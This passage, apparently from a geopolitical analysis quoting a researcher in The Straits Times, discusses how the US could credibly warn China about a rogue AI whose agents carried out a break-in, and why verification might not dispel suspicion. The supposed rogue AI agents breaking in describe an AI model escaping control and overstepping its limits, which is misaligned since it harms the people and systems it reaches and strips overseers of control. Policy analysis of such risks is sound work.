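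Beijing may also suspect that a warning is cover for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not deliberate. Washington could make its warning more believable by keeping its forces away from the region and inviting Chinese engineers to the site. But the engineers could confirm that Washington had accurately reported a real rogue AI without learning whether Washington was also using the emergency as an excuse to move forces it already wanted to move.
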